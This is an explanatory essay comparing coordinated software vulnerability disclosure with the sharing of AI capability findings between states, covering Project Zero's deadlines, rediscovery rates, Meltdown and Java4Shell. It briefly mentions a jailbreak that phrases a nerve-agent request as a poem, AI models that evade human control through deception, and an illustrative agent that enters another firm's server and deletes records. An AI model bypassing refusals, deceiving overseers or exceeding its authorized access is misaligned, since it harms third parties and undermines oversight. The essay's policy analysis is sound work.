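# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a model for sharing AI capability findings between countries

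## Software vulnerabilities, AI capability findings and the problem of hoarding

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means privately telling a product's maker about a security weakness, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing the weakness. Security researchers and software companies have worked roughly this way for decades. More recently, some AI policy researchers have suggested a similar practice for evidence that an AI system can do something dangerous, such as break into computers or help design a pathogen. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) sets out such a process for the United States. Sharing between countries is harder, because a state that holds such evidence may prefer to keep it from a rival.

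### How coordinated disclosure works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break its security. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed vulnerability reports between researchers and software makers since 1988. The definition in its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* covers any condition or behavior that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A patch is an update from the maker that repairs the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, usually because the maker does not know about it.

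A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that carries reports between finders and makers. An embargo is the agreed period in which those who know of a vulnerability keep it secret while someone prepares a fix. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes it as an informal agreement with a fixed end, lasting from a few days to a few months, which any participant may leave at any time. Leaving carries no legal penalty, but the other participants may exclude whoever leaves from the next case.

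The following example of the steps is invented. Clinics in several countries run the same program on their own servers to exchange X-ray images. A researcher installs a copy at home and discovers that the server skips the password check and opens the archive when a login request has no password field. She does not yet know whether the fault lies in the program or in her setup, so she validates the finding by repeating the request on a second machine with the default settings. It works there too. She then writes only enough code to demonstrate the problem, and does not try it on a real clinic.

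She then reports the flaw privately to the maker. The maker has a published disclosure policy with a contact address, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners recommend in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The policy also promises that the maker will not sue people who test in good faith. In a survey that Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) cite in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, 60% of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a maker. The maker answers within two or three business days, and the two sides agree on an embargo of, say, sixty days. If nobody had answered, or if the faulty login code had turned up in the products of five other companies, she could have gone to a coordinator.

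The maker's engineers then reproduce the fault on their own machines. Many reports fail at this point because the sender left out a detail, misjudged the harm or described something the maker already knew. This one has none of these problems. The engineers rank the fault as severe, write a patch, look for the same mistake elsewhere in their code and send the patch to the researcher, who confirms that the trick no longer works.

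On the agreed day the company releases the patch with an advisory, a public notice of which versions have the flaw and what users should do. The advisory carries a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that gives each disclosed vulnerability one identifier, so that a clinic's technician and a security company can be sure they mean the same flaw. The clinics then have to install the patch. A program that updates itself can be patched on many machines before anyone reads the advisory, but a clinic with its own server usually acts only after someone has told it to, which is why CERT/CC places publication ahead of installation in its list of phases. Attackers can read the advisory too, so a clinic that delays is in more danger than it was before the advisory came out. CISA and its partners still advise against "silent fixes", in which a company patches a flaw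 without announcing it, because far fewer users install an update when nobody has explained what it is for.

### Where the practice came from

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, never fully settled, between people who wanted to publish everything at once ("full disclosure") and people who wanted to tell nobody. The usual argument against full disclosure, given by the software company Red Hat, is that publishing details before a patch exists gives attackers a period in which users cannot defend themselves. The argument against secrecy rests largely on rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds a flaw that has been kept secret. A software maker that neither fixes nor discloses a reported flaw cannot know who else knows about it. Householder and colleagues cite earlier research which found that neither extreme is best for society.

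People also disagreed about what to call the middle course. Many called it "responsible disclosure", but software makers then used the phrase to criticize researchers who published before a patch was ready, and researchers used it to criticize makers who took too long. CERT/CC and several other organizations settled on "coordinated", which doesn't imply that either side is to blame.

Two international standards set out the maker's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a maker receives reports and publishes remedies, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers what the company does internally between those two steps. The first edition of 29147 dates from 2014. The second, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), is for makers who choose to practice disclosure, and ISO/IEC confirmed it as current in 2024. Householder and colleagues wrote the first version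 of CERT/CC's own guide in 2017 as a record of what had worked, and stated that it was not a standard.

The CISA guide of July 2026 shows that coordinated disclosure already crosses borders, but with limits. It was written by agencies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which are all friendly countries. The guide tells software makers to accept reports regardless of the finder's nationality, but adds that sanctions may rule out work with some parties. It also recommends that companies that build software for governments keep their disclosures private.

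### Flaws, capability findings and incidents

People report at least three different kinds of thing about AI systems, and CVD suits them unequally.

An AI flaw is a fault that lets a system behave against its maker's intent or policy. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but complies when the request comes as a poem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw much as CERT/CC defines a vulnerability, except that the policy may concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. This similarity is useful for disclosure because the finder can tell the system's maker about the flaw and wait while the maker retrains the model or filters the requests. The main complication is that one trick may work on many companies' models, and the finder then has to tell each company.

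An AI incident is an event in which a system has caused harm or acted without authorization. For example, a company tells an AI agent to tidy its files, and the agent gets into another firm's server and deletes records there. An incident usually has a victim who has suffered a loss and wants an explanation.

A capability finding is evidence, usually from testing, that an AI system can do something dangerous, whether or not the system has a flaw. For example, testers might give an unreleased model the code of a common operating system and watch it find an unknown vulnerability and write a working attack without help. This would be a capability finding even though the model did what the testers asked and nobody was harmed. O'Brien and colleagues call such abilities "dual-use capabilities" and borrow a definition from a 2023 US executive order. It covers models that make it much easier for non-experts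 to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that can evade human control through deception. Many of the experts they interviewed thought definitions like this were too vague. With a vague definition, two laboratories could disagree about whether the same test result gave them anything to report.

In the scheme of Longpre and colleagues, a capability finding is probably closest to a "hazard", a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The three kinds can also make one another worse. A model with the hacking ability just described is much more dangerous if the poem trick works on it too.

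### A finding without a repair

CVD needs a maker who can fix the product, but with a capability finding there may be no such person. A model's ability to spot weaknesses in code also makes it valuable to the programmers who pay for it, so its developer cannot simply remove that ability. The developer can delay the release, train the model to refuse certain requests or limit who may use it. These measures protect people from that one model but do little about the next one, since, as O'Brien and colleagues note, abilities that only the most advanced models have today may later appear in models behind the frontier. The difficulty is plainer in one of their worked examples, an improvement to an open-source tool for biological design, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

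For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues direct reports to "defenders", meaning government agencies and others who can address the danger from outside the model. Any repair takes place in systems such as hospital networks or power grids. It may involve thousands of organizations, and it has no natural completion date that could serve as the end of an embargo.

AI capability findings also differ from software vulnerabilities in who is likely to make them. Almost anyone can stumble on a software vulnerability. Householder and colleagues mention a five-year-old in San Diego who got into his father's Xbox Live account by holding down the space bar. Testing an unreleased AI model requires access that its developer controls, so the likely finders are the developer's own staff, evaluators it has invited, and government institutes. O'Brien and colleagues propose that US agencies run some of these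 tests and that the coordinator be part of the US government. There is a good domestic case for this, because the government can warn the people who run the grid. But it also means that a state, or a company answerable to one, holds the finding from the start, and either may have reasons to keep it from foreigners.

Those reasons have some merit. If a government institute found that a new model could discover weaknesses in the software that controls power stations, and a rival country ran much of the same software, a warning could help the rival's engineers inspect their systems and isolate the worst of them before an attack. But the rival's AI developers would also learn from the warning that the capability is within reach. Any details about how the testers elicited it, such as which tools they attached to the model, would make it quicker to copy. A capability report stays useful to imitators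 until they have the capability themselves, whereas a software vulnerability report loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the patch.

The two uses call for somewhat different facts. A list of exposed programs helps an engineer in the power station but reveals little about the model's training. Still, a government that fears helping its rival at all can easily stay silent. Hoarding means keeping a vulnerability or capability finding secret for one's own advantage when others could use it to protect themselves. A state can hoard by withholding a finding from a rival even while it shares the finding freely with its own hospitals and banks.

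### Five questions for every case

Software makers, intelligence agencies and AI companies have handled dangerous knowledge in very different ways, and five questions allow a comparison between them.

1. Who learns first? In ordinary CVD it is the maker, and after that as few others as the repair requires, because every additional person makes a leak more likely. Some parties receive advance notice, which is information given to them before the public has it. A government can write itself into that early group by law, as China did with its 2021 rule on reporting vulnerabilities to the state.

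2. What can the recipient repair? The maker of the X-ray program could remove the fault entirely. A foreign ministry that hears about a model's hacking ability can at best protect some of the targets, and only if the report says which ones they are.

3. What forces disclosure? In software the pressure comes from the finder, who can always go public. In CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, the agency reminds US government departments that anyone who holds vulnerability information can publish it at any time, without notice. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used products, turned this power into a routine with a disclosure deadline, a publication date fixed when the report is made. A government tester bound by secrecy laws has no such freedom.

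4. What does silence gain? The holder of a zero-day can use it for spying or attack until somebody else finds it or the maker happens to fix it. The holder of a capability finding gains a lead over rivals, and the length of that lead weighs heavily in any state's calculation about whether to speak.

5. Do both sides trust the go-between? CERT/CC advises everyone in CVD to presume that a person who reports a problem means well. Householder and colleagues attach a caution even among friends: an adversary may send in a report to learn how an organization responds, or to distract it. Between rival states the caution would probably swallow the presumption. The coordinators have national ties as well. The US Department of Defense funded the 2017 CERT/CC guide. CISA takes part in the US equities process, in which the government decides whether to disclose a vulnerability it knows of or keep it for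 its own use. The agency states in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* that vulnerabilities which people report through its disclosure program do not go through that process. An American researcher may well find this assurance sufficient. An official in Beijing would have no way to check it.

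## Google Project Zero's disclosure deadline

Since 2014, Google's Project Zero has stated in its vulnerability reports to software makers when it will publish the details. For years the notice began, "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline" (Google Project Zero, 2019). In November 2026 the team announced that it would cut the period to 60 days and later to 30, largely because AI systems had made it more likely that someone else would find the same bug in the meantime.

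### Why the finder fixes the date in advance

A company that receives a private bug report has a reason to delay fixing the bug. Writing and testing a patch takes engineers away from other work, while an unpatched flaw does the company little harm as long as outsiders don't know about it. It can also nearly always give an honest reason for needing more time. If the finder judges each request on its merits, a company that starts late gets a longer embargo than one that starts immediately.

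Under a fixed deadline, a software maker can no longer keep a flaw secret for longer by delaying the patch. The finder commits at the outset to publish on a certain day, whether or not a patch exists. The maker can only decide whether its users will have a patch by then, so it does best to start early.

The threat to publish is hard to make believable, because publishing an unpatched flaw may hurt the users the finder wants to protect, and a maker might bet that the finder will relent. Project Zero reports to the same companies repeatedly, so they can judge the threat by its record. Willis (2025), writing for the team, announced that within about a week of each report it would publicly name the maker, the product and the date on which the deadline expires. This makes backing down more embarrassing, since anyone can check whether the team kept to its deadline. In early November 2026, Google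 Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed, for example, a report on Apple's macOS filed on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

Unlike Project Zero, OpenAI usually publishes only after the maker has agreed, according to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). A maker can therefore try to keep a flaw secret by withholding consent, though OpenAI reserves the right to make some exceptions.

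### From 90 days to 30

Project Zero has changed its rule several times, mostly the part about what happens after the maker releases a patch. The table shows how each version applies to the same bug, which the maker patches 47 days after the report.

| Rule | Start | When the details become public |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2014 | Between day 47 and day 90, at the researchers' discretion |
| Full 90 | January 2020 | Day 90 |
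| 90 + 30 | 2021 | Day 77 |
| Full 90 | November 2026 | Day 90 |
| Full 60 | 2 February 2027 | Day 60 |
| Full 30 | 3 January 2028 | Day 30, which is 17 days before the patch |

Under the original rule, Project Zero sometimes published early once a patch was out, so a maker that worked quickly could leave its users less time to install the patch, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero firms up 90-day disclosure policy*. The 2020 trial gave everyone the full 90 days. By then, makers were fixing 97.7% of the vulnerabilities the team reported within the deadline, according to a Project Zero post that Security Magazine quotes.

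Makers then complained that 90 days left too little time for users to install patches, as NetSec.news' *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports. In response, Willis (2021) announced "90 + 30", which gave the maker up to 90 days to write a patch and its users another 30 to install it. This weakened the principle slightly, because within these limits a maker that took longer to patch could keep the details private for longer. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a maker that patches on day 83 and keeps the details private until day 113, more than a month longer than the maker in the table. A maker that needed up to 14 days beyond the 90 could ask for a grace period, and the details then came out on day 120.

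The "Full X" policy of 13 November 2026 ends this. X is the number of days between report and publication, and it stays the same whatever the maker does about the patch. The first stage is more lenient than the old rule for makers that patch within 60 days, as the table shows, and stricter for slower ones. Once X falls, the policy becomes stricter than the old rule for nearly all makers.

Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* gives the team's reasons. Large language models (LLMs) help attackers find bugs and make it more likely that several parties will find the same one during an embargo. They also help attackers compare patched code with the old version, see what the maker changed and write an exploit (a working attack). Project Zero now assumes that this takes no time, in which case an extra month of silence after a patch mainly gives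 users a false sense of safety. The team also finds several bugs a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to argue with makers over whether each one counts as fixed.

Three exceptions remain:

- If attackers are already using the bug, a separate Google policy applies, which normally allows seven days.
- If someone else has published the details, Project Zero may publish its own.
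- If the maker asks Project Zero to publish the details, it can do so.

All three can bring publication forward but cannot delay it. However, the team says it will still allow more time for hardware flaws on rare occasions, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

### Anthropic's rule and the dispute over severity

On 16 November 2026, three days after Project Zero's announcement, the AI company Anthropic shortened its deadlines for bugs that its Claude models find in other people's software. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will publish bugs of high or critical severity after 30 days and all others after 45, down from 90 days for both. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) lists the other changes. Anthropic will aim to bring in a coordinator after 15 days without an answer, instead of 30. Once a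 patch is available, it will withhold the full technical details for 30 days, down from 45. Project Zero has just abolished a similar month-long delay.

The two organizations disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. In a post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Project Zero argues that a bug's severity changes the harm to users but not the chance that attackers will find it. This is probably true, but expected harm depends on both, and a maker with few engineers should assign them to the bugs that would do the most damage. A longer deadline for minor bugs helps it do so. Project Zero has less need to distinguish bugs by severity because it reports only those it already considers serious.

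Project Zero's rule is harder to game. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the March 2026 version of its policy, states that the company will generally defer to the maker when they disagree about severity. Anthropic says it has since changed only the deadlines. If it still defers on severity, a maker can gain 15 days by rating a serious bug as moderate.

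Anthropic has also been slower to publish reports once a deadline passes. In November it was still withholding some serious reports that had passed the old 90-day deadline, and it gave the software's makers 30 more days. The extension may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but other makers may conclude that the next deadline is negotiable too.

### How likely is it that someone else finds the bug?

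An embargo protects users only while nobody hostile knows about the flaw. Older evidence suggested that it was fairly safe to assume nobody did. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research that has not yet been peer reviewed, cites a 2017 RAND Corporation estimate by Ablon and Bogart that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) is usually quoted for a higher figure, about 15 to 20% a year. That figure comes from bugs reported to makers rather than from a secret stock of zero-days, so the two need not contradict each other.

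An annual rate can be converted into the risk during an embargo. If r is the share of bugs that someone else finds within a year, then 1 − r is the chance that a bug stays private for the whole year. Raising this to the power of days/365 gives the chance that it stays private for that number of days. The chance of rediscovery is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^(days/365).

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every day and for every bug. The 90% rate in the third row of this table is assumed for illustration, not measured.

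| Annual rate r | 90 days | 60 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 43% | 32% | 17% |

At the 2017 rediscovery rates, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 prevents a rediscovery in fewer than four of every 100 cases, a small benefit given the extra strain on software makers. At a rediscovery rate of 90%, the same cut prevents a rediscovery in about 26 of every 100 cases. The argument for shorter deadlines therefore depends heavily on how far the rediscovery rate has risen.

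Software makers' experience suggests that the rediscovery rate has risen, at least for some programs. Bagnall (2026), in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a free file-sharing program, are reported more than once. If all those repeats had arrived within 90 days, running the formula backwards would give an annual rate of about 81%. Both the estimate and the 90-day assumption are rough guesses, but the result makes the 90% in the table look less implausible. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, although this count would grow with the total number of reports even if the rate stayed the same. However, another contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had sent about a dozen bugs to one large project and had not heard that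 any was a duplicate.

In experiments, different AI models have found some of the same defects. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched a December 2025 version of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They produced 110 findings, which covered 70 separate defects. The models found only 58 of the 228 vulnerabilities that updates fixed over the following nine months.

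*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could rediscover 95 published vulnerabilities that AI systems had originally found. The best single model found 65 in four passes, and all ten together found 84. This test favors rediscovery, because an AI system had already found every bug in it. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reported a much lower rate for six bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access. Three public models had 18 attempts each. GPT-5.5 found the right bug five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 never.

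None of these results is an annual rate. How often people rediscover a bug depends on how many of them use a capable model to search the same program, and far more people do that for the Linux kernel than for a clinic's X-ray software. The 2017 rates are probably now too low for widely used open-source code but may still be about right for obscure software.

A duplicate report also does less harm than an attack, since the second finder has told the maker too. Lbath and colleagues mention a worse case from October 2026, in which three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language common on websites, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. Confirmed attacks were rare in a broader study by the security company VulnCheck, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The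 study found them for 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI, or 1.3%, roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities.

### What makers and maintainers object to

Before setting the schedule, Project Zero asked the companies that receive most of its reports for their views. They worried most that a sudden change would give attackers unpatched bugs while makers were still learning to work faster. Project Zero partly agreed. It thinks secrecy is less useful than it used to be but still has some value, so it delayed the 30-day rule until 2028.

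Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a case that shows the phone maker's side of this problem. Project Zero reported flaws in Google's own Pixel phones in November 2025, and Google's Android team patched them 71 days later, well within the deadline. The details would have come out 11 days before the patch under Full 60, and 41 days before it under Full 30.

Makers also warned that they might fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones from other finders because Project Zero's had a stricter deadline, and that some might stop trying if they had no hope of meeting it. The delay until 2028 addresses the second concern better than the first, which would apply to any strict deadline that only some finders enforce.

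The security researcher Marcus Hutchins raised a related objection in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, predicting that the people who maintain free software, often without pay, would eventually burn out and give up. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every bug the team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

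Her reply is strong evidence about Project Zero's own reports, which are few and carefully prepared, but it offers little evidence about bulk reporting. By early November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629. Across several programs, Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed 58 to 94% of selected reports but 5 to 26% of those sent in bulk. The programs differed in other ways too, so bulk reporting may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before it sends large batches, and to include a suggested patch where it can.

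It is uncertain whether larger companies can meet a 30-day deadline. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure program that gives makers 120 days. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days. This could mean that makers use whatever time they get and would work faster under a shorter deadline. Google's Chrome team has shown that much faster work is possible, fixing outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, but browsers update themselves, unlike many other products.

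Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, would go further than Project Zero. According to Hackaday, he treats any bug reported with the help of AI as already public, so it would have no embargo.

### What the deadline takes for granted

The deadline works only if the finder is free to publish. Project Zero can set a deadline for a bug in Apple's software because Apple has no power to cancel it. A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement, or who works for a government that can classify the result, may set the same deadline, but the developer will know that someone else decides whether the tester can publish on that date. The developer can then wait and lobby whoever makes that decision.

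It also assumes that the maker can repair the fault in time. Because this is doubtful in some cases, Project Zero may allow longer for hardware, and Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. In these cases a fixed date could expose users without giving them any way to protect themselves.

A capability finding may meet neither condition, because secrecy laws may bind the tester and the repairs may be needed outside the model, in systems such as power grids. Most grid operators would hardly have begun to prepare thirty days after a report.

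## Advance warning across borders in Meltdown and Java4Shell

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on one maker to fix a flaw. When many companies' products share the flaw, they also have to wait for each other, because whoever publishes first exposes the customers of any company that hasn't finished its patch. Somebody must then decide which companies and governments hear about the flaw in advance. In 2017 Intel reportedly told Chinese customers about flaws in its processors before it told the US government. In 2026 the security company Calif warned the governments of a Western intelligence alliance about a flaw in Java, and nobody has said publicly whether anyone in China received the same warning.

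### Who belongs in the circle

The main guidance on such cases is *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) developed it with an agency of the US Commerce Department because the ISO standards deal mostly with one finder and one maker. It sorts companies by their place in the supply chain. An upstream vendor makes a component that downstream vendors build into their own products, and vendors at the same level are peers. The OpenJDK project, for example, writes the shared open-source code for Java, a widely used programming language. Amazon and Red Hat each build their own version of Java from that code, so they are downstream of OpenJDK and peers of each other.

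Upstream vendors, downstream vendors and their peers all have a claim to early notice. The upstream vendor has to write the fix. Downstream vendors need time to test it and deliver it to their users. Peers need to know because when one company publishes a patch, attackers may learn where to look in a competitor's product. FIRST adds "defenders", such as the makers of security software, who can prepare to detect attacks if they get enough detail at the right moment.

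Failing to tell a peer about a flaw can do harm for years. FIRST cites httpoxy, a flaw in the way web servers pass information to programs. Someone discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated how many products had it until attackers were using it in 2016. It then needed 14 separate CVE numbers. In another case, one program for looking up internet addresses had protection against a serious flaw in 1999, but many similar programs lacked it until 2008.

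FIRST sets no limit on how many parties can be warned in advance. It recommends that vendors build trusted channels before they need them, that one coordinator lead if several are involved, and that a sharing group consider expelling a member who leaks. It defines each role by what a party can do about the flaw. A government can therefore qualify as a coordinator or as the defender of its own networks, but it has no special claim to be told first, and a company's nationality is not a factor.

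### Meltdown and Spectre

Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. In 2017, researchers found that this leaves traces a program can use to work out data it has no permission to read, such as another program's passwords. They identified two kinds of attack. Meltdown affected mainly Intel's processors, while Spectre affected nearly all modern processors, including designs from Intel, AMD and Arm. No single company could fix either one. Intel could supply new low-level code for its chips, but Microsoft, Apple and the Linux developers also had to change their operating systems, and cloud companies had to update huge numbers of servers.

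| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Google Project Zero reports the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Later in 2017 | Other research teams report the same flaws independently |
| Late 2017 | Linux developers work on a repair in public without explaining its real purpose |
| 26 December 2017 | An AMD engineer writes publicly that AMD's chips don't need the repair, and his reason hints at the flaw |
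| 2 January 2018 | The technology site The Register reports a serious flaw in Intel's processors |
| 3 January 2018 | Google, Intel and the other researchers publish |
| 9 January 2018 | The date on which they had planned to publish |

Meltdown stayed secret for 216 days, more than twice Project Zero's usual 90, and became public six days earlier than planned. The Linux fix had already revealed much of the secret. Linux developers review code in public, so outsiders could see them rushing through a large change that slowed computers down, and could guess that there was a serious reason for it.

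Many organizations that ran affected machines knew nothing until then. Joyent, an American cloud company, complained that others had a head start of about six months. CERT/CC had no advance notice either. It first advised users to replace their processors, but soon changed its advice to installing updates.

On 28 January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told a small group of customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, about the flaws before it told the US government. The claim about the government is well established, since a US official told the newspaper that the Department of Homeland Security had learned of the flaws from the news, and Intel later confirmed to Congress that it had not told the government before they became public. The claim about Chinese firms relied on unnamed sources but is very likely true, since Lenovo had advice for its customers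 ready on 3 January. Arm also acknowledged at a Senate hearing that it had notified its customers in China.

It is much less certain that Beijing learned anything from this. Jake Williams, a former employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the Journal that Beijing almost certainly had, because Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba called the suggestion baseless, and Lenovo said a confidentiality agreement had protected the information. No public evidence shows that the Chinese government received the details early or used them.

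On 24 January, a few days before the Journal's report, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to seven technology companies about the embargo and its effect on companies outside it. Intel replied that it had told only companies that could help protect users, and that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it had left the chipmakers to decide whether to tell governments. At the Senate hearing in July, Senator Bill Nelson said it was highly likely that the Chinese government had known about the flaws.

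Intel's explanation closely matches the reasoning FIRST later gave. Lenovo makes computers and Alibaba runs a large cloud service, so both had repairs to test and install. Although the Department of Homeland Security could not have rewritten Intel's code, it could have prepared advice for federal agencies and power companies. Intel told the Journal that it had meant to inform the government before 9 January but that the early publication prevented this. By that account, Intel agreed that the government should hear before the public but planned to wait until the last days of a seven-month embargo, when the news was most likely to leak first.

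### Java4Shell

On 17 November 2026, Calif published its account of Java4Shell, a flaw in OpenJDK that can let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Volz and Freedman's *AI helps find major security bug in Java* reports that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java, as do banks, hospitals and government agencies with national security missions. According to ITPro's *Java4Shell*, Calif found the flaw with GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI had released on 5 November to a small group of approved security clients. Calif says its researcher Quang Luong found the flaw in an hour and built a working attack in two more, and that the model cost less than $200 to run.

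Those figures do not include Luong's skill. According to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026), he chose which complicated parts of OpenJDK to search, and most of the model's early findings were useless. The model found this flaw after about 20 minutes of persistent prompting. Still, most companies that rely on Java could easily afford the sum, and so could a criminal group.

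Volz and Freedman report that Calif's researchers then spent several days coordinating with large companies, including Google and Microsoft, and with government agencies across the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If Calif first used the model on its release date, the whole embargo lasted at most 12 days, but Calif may have had access earlier.

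The secret then leaked, and Calif announced on 17 November that it was publishing early as a result, Hackaday reports. Oracle, which owns the Java trademark, and the OpenJDK project released patches that afternoon, and Calif then published its write-up. Nobody has reported how long the embargo was supposed to last. Oracle's patch came out in a monthly update with more than 600 others, so it was probably almost ready, and Oracle's customers may have lost very little time to the leak.

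Some others fared worse. Financial Express' *What is Java4Shell, and how can companies protect themselves* describes Amazon as having fixed its builds while Red Hat was still preparing patches for its own. Red Hat was behind even though it helps to maintain OpenJDK. As of 18 November nobody had reported an attack, according to Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026), and several security companies considered the flaw difficult to exploit. It affects only certain versions of Java on certain processors. Calif did not publish its attacks on particular products, to give users time to update, but its chief executive expects unpatched systems to remain at risk for five to ten years.

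This was Calif's second leak in two months. In October 2026 the details of PHP2Shell, a vulnerability Calif had found in PHP, leaked before the embargo ended, forcing the PHP project to hurry its release. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives estimates of between two million and more than five million exposed machines. Akamai, which sells protection for websites, mostly blames what people did after the leak. One company confirmed it but withheld the technical details until the patch was out. An independent researcher published working code before then, and the PHP project could only ask people to wait.

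### Did anyone in China have advance notice?

It is not known whether Chinese makers of Java builds or the Chinese authorities had advance notice of Java4Shell. Volz and Freedman name the five governments, Google and Microsoft, but they give the two companies only as examples and do not mention China.

Chinese companies had reason to want a warning, because Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all produce their own builds of OpenJDK, and any build that includes the faulty code would have the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* lists ten affected builds, none of them Chinese, but the list covers only some of the products built from the same code.

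A Chinese company might have learned of Java4Shell before publication, whatever Calif told governments, if it had an employee in OpenJDK's private Vulnerability Group. Members of the group receive reports, write the fix together and agree on a secret publication date that gives their employers time to prepare updates. The group admits OpenJDK contributors who sign a confidentiality agreement, have a good record with security issues, and either are recognized experts or hold, or work for a company that holds, a particular Java license. These rules don't bar a Chinese company's engineer, although Oracle, an American company, always appoints the group's leader, who checks each candidate before the existing members vote.

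Cybersecurity360's *Java4Shell* (2026) quotes Maurizio Siracusa, a security consultant, as saying that someone publicly proposed the fix in September and that the proposal stayed visible for almost two months before the project closed it without adopting it. If he is right, anyone who read OpenJDK's proposed changes closely could also have discovered the flaw, much as outsiders discovered Meltdown from the Linux fix.

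The dates of official warnings are weak evidence of which agencies knew in advance. The American and Canadian cyber agencies issued alerts on 17 November. The Vanguard USA's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Java Flaw* (2026) reports that the Canadians contributed to the American alert, which fits Calif's account of working with the alliance. India and Switzerland, which are outside the alliance, followed on 18 November. But a competent agency could write a short warning within hours of Oracle's patch without advance notice, and one that knew in advance might still wait a day.

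### A wide circle or a narrow one

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organizations in an embargo and with the embargo's length. Suppose each organization has a 0.1% chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others. The chance that the secret survives is then 0.999 to the power of the number of organizations times the number of months. Over seven months, about the length of the Meltdown embargo, that chance is 87% with 20 organizations and 50% with 100. Over a single month, it is 90% with 100 organizations. The 0.1% figure is invented, but the calculation shows that a shorter embargo, such as Project Zero now wants, could leave room for more members.

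The real cases do not fit the formula neatly. Meltdown stayed secret for seven months even though many large companies knew about it. Java4Shell leaked much faster, but nobody has published how many people knew, and Hackaday's account does not identify who leaked it. Outsiders may also rediscover a flaw during a long embargo, however few people know about it.

Limiting early warning to allies has a different drawback. Every server with the flaw needed a repair, whether it was in Ohio, Mumbai or Shanghai. Early notice would have helped even before the patch existed, because administrators can switch off the faulty feature with a single setting. A hospital in a Five Eyes country might have benefited from its government's preparations, while one in India had to wait for the public announcement.

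The alliance's agencies spy on foreign networks as well as defending their own. For a few days they may have known about a way into other countries' servers that the owners did not know about. Nothing suggests that any of them used it, but a Chinese official could reason about the NSA as Williams and Nelson reasoned about Beijing in 2018. An outsider could not tell whether the agencies kept quiet only while Oracle finished its patch, which would be an ordinary embargo, or valued the delay for their own operations, which would be hoarding.

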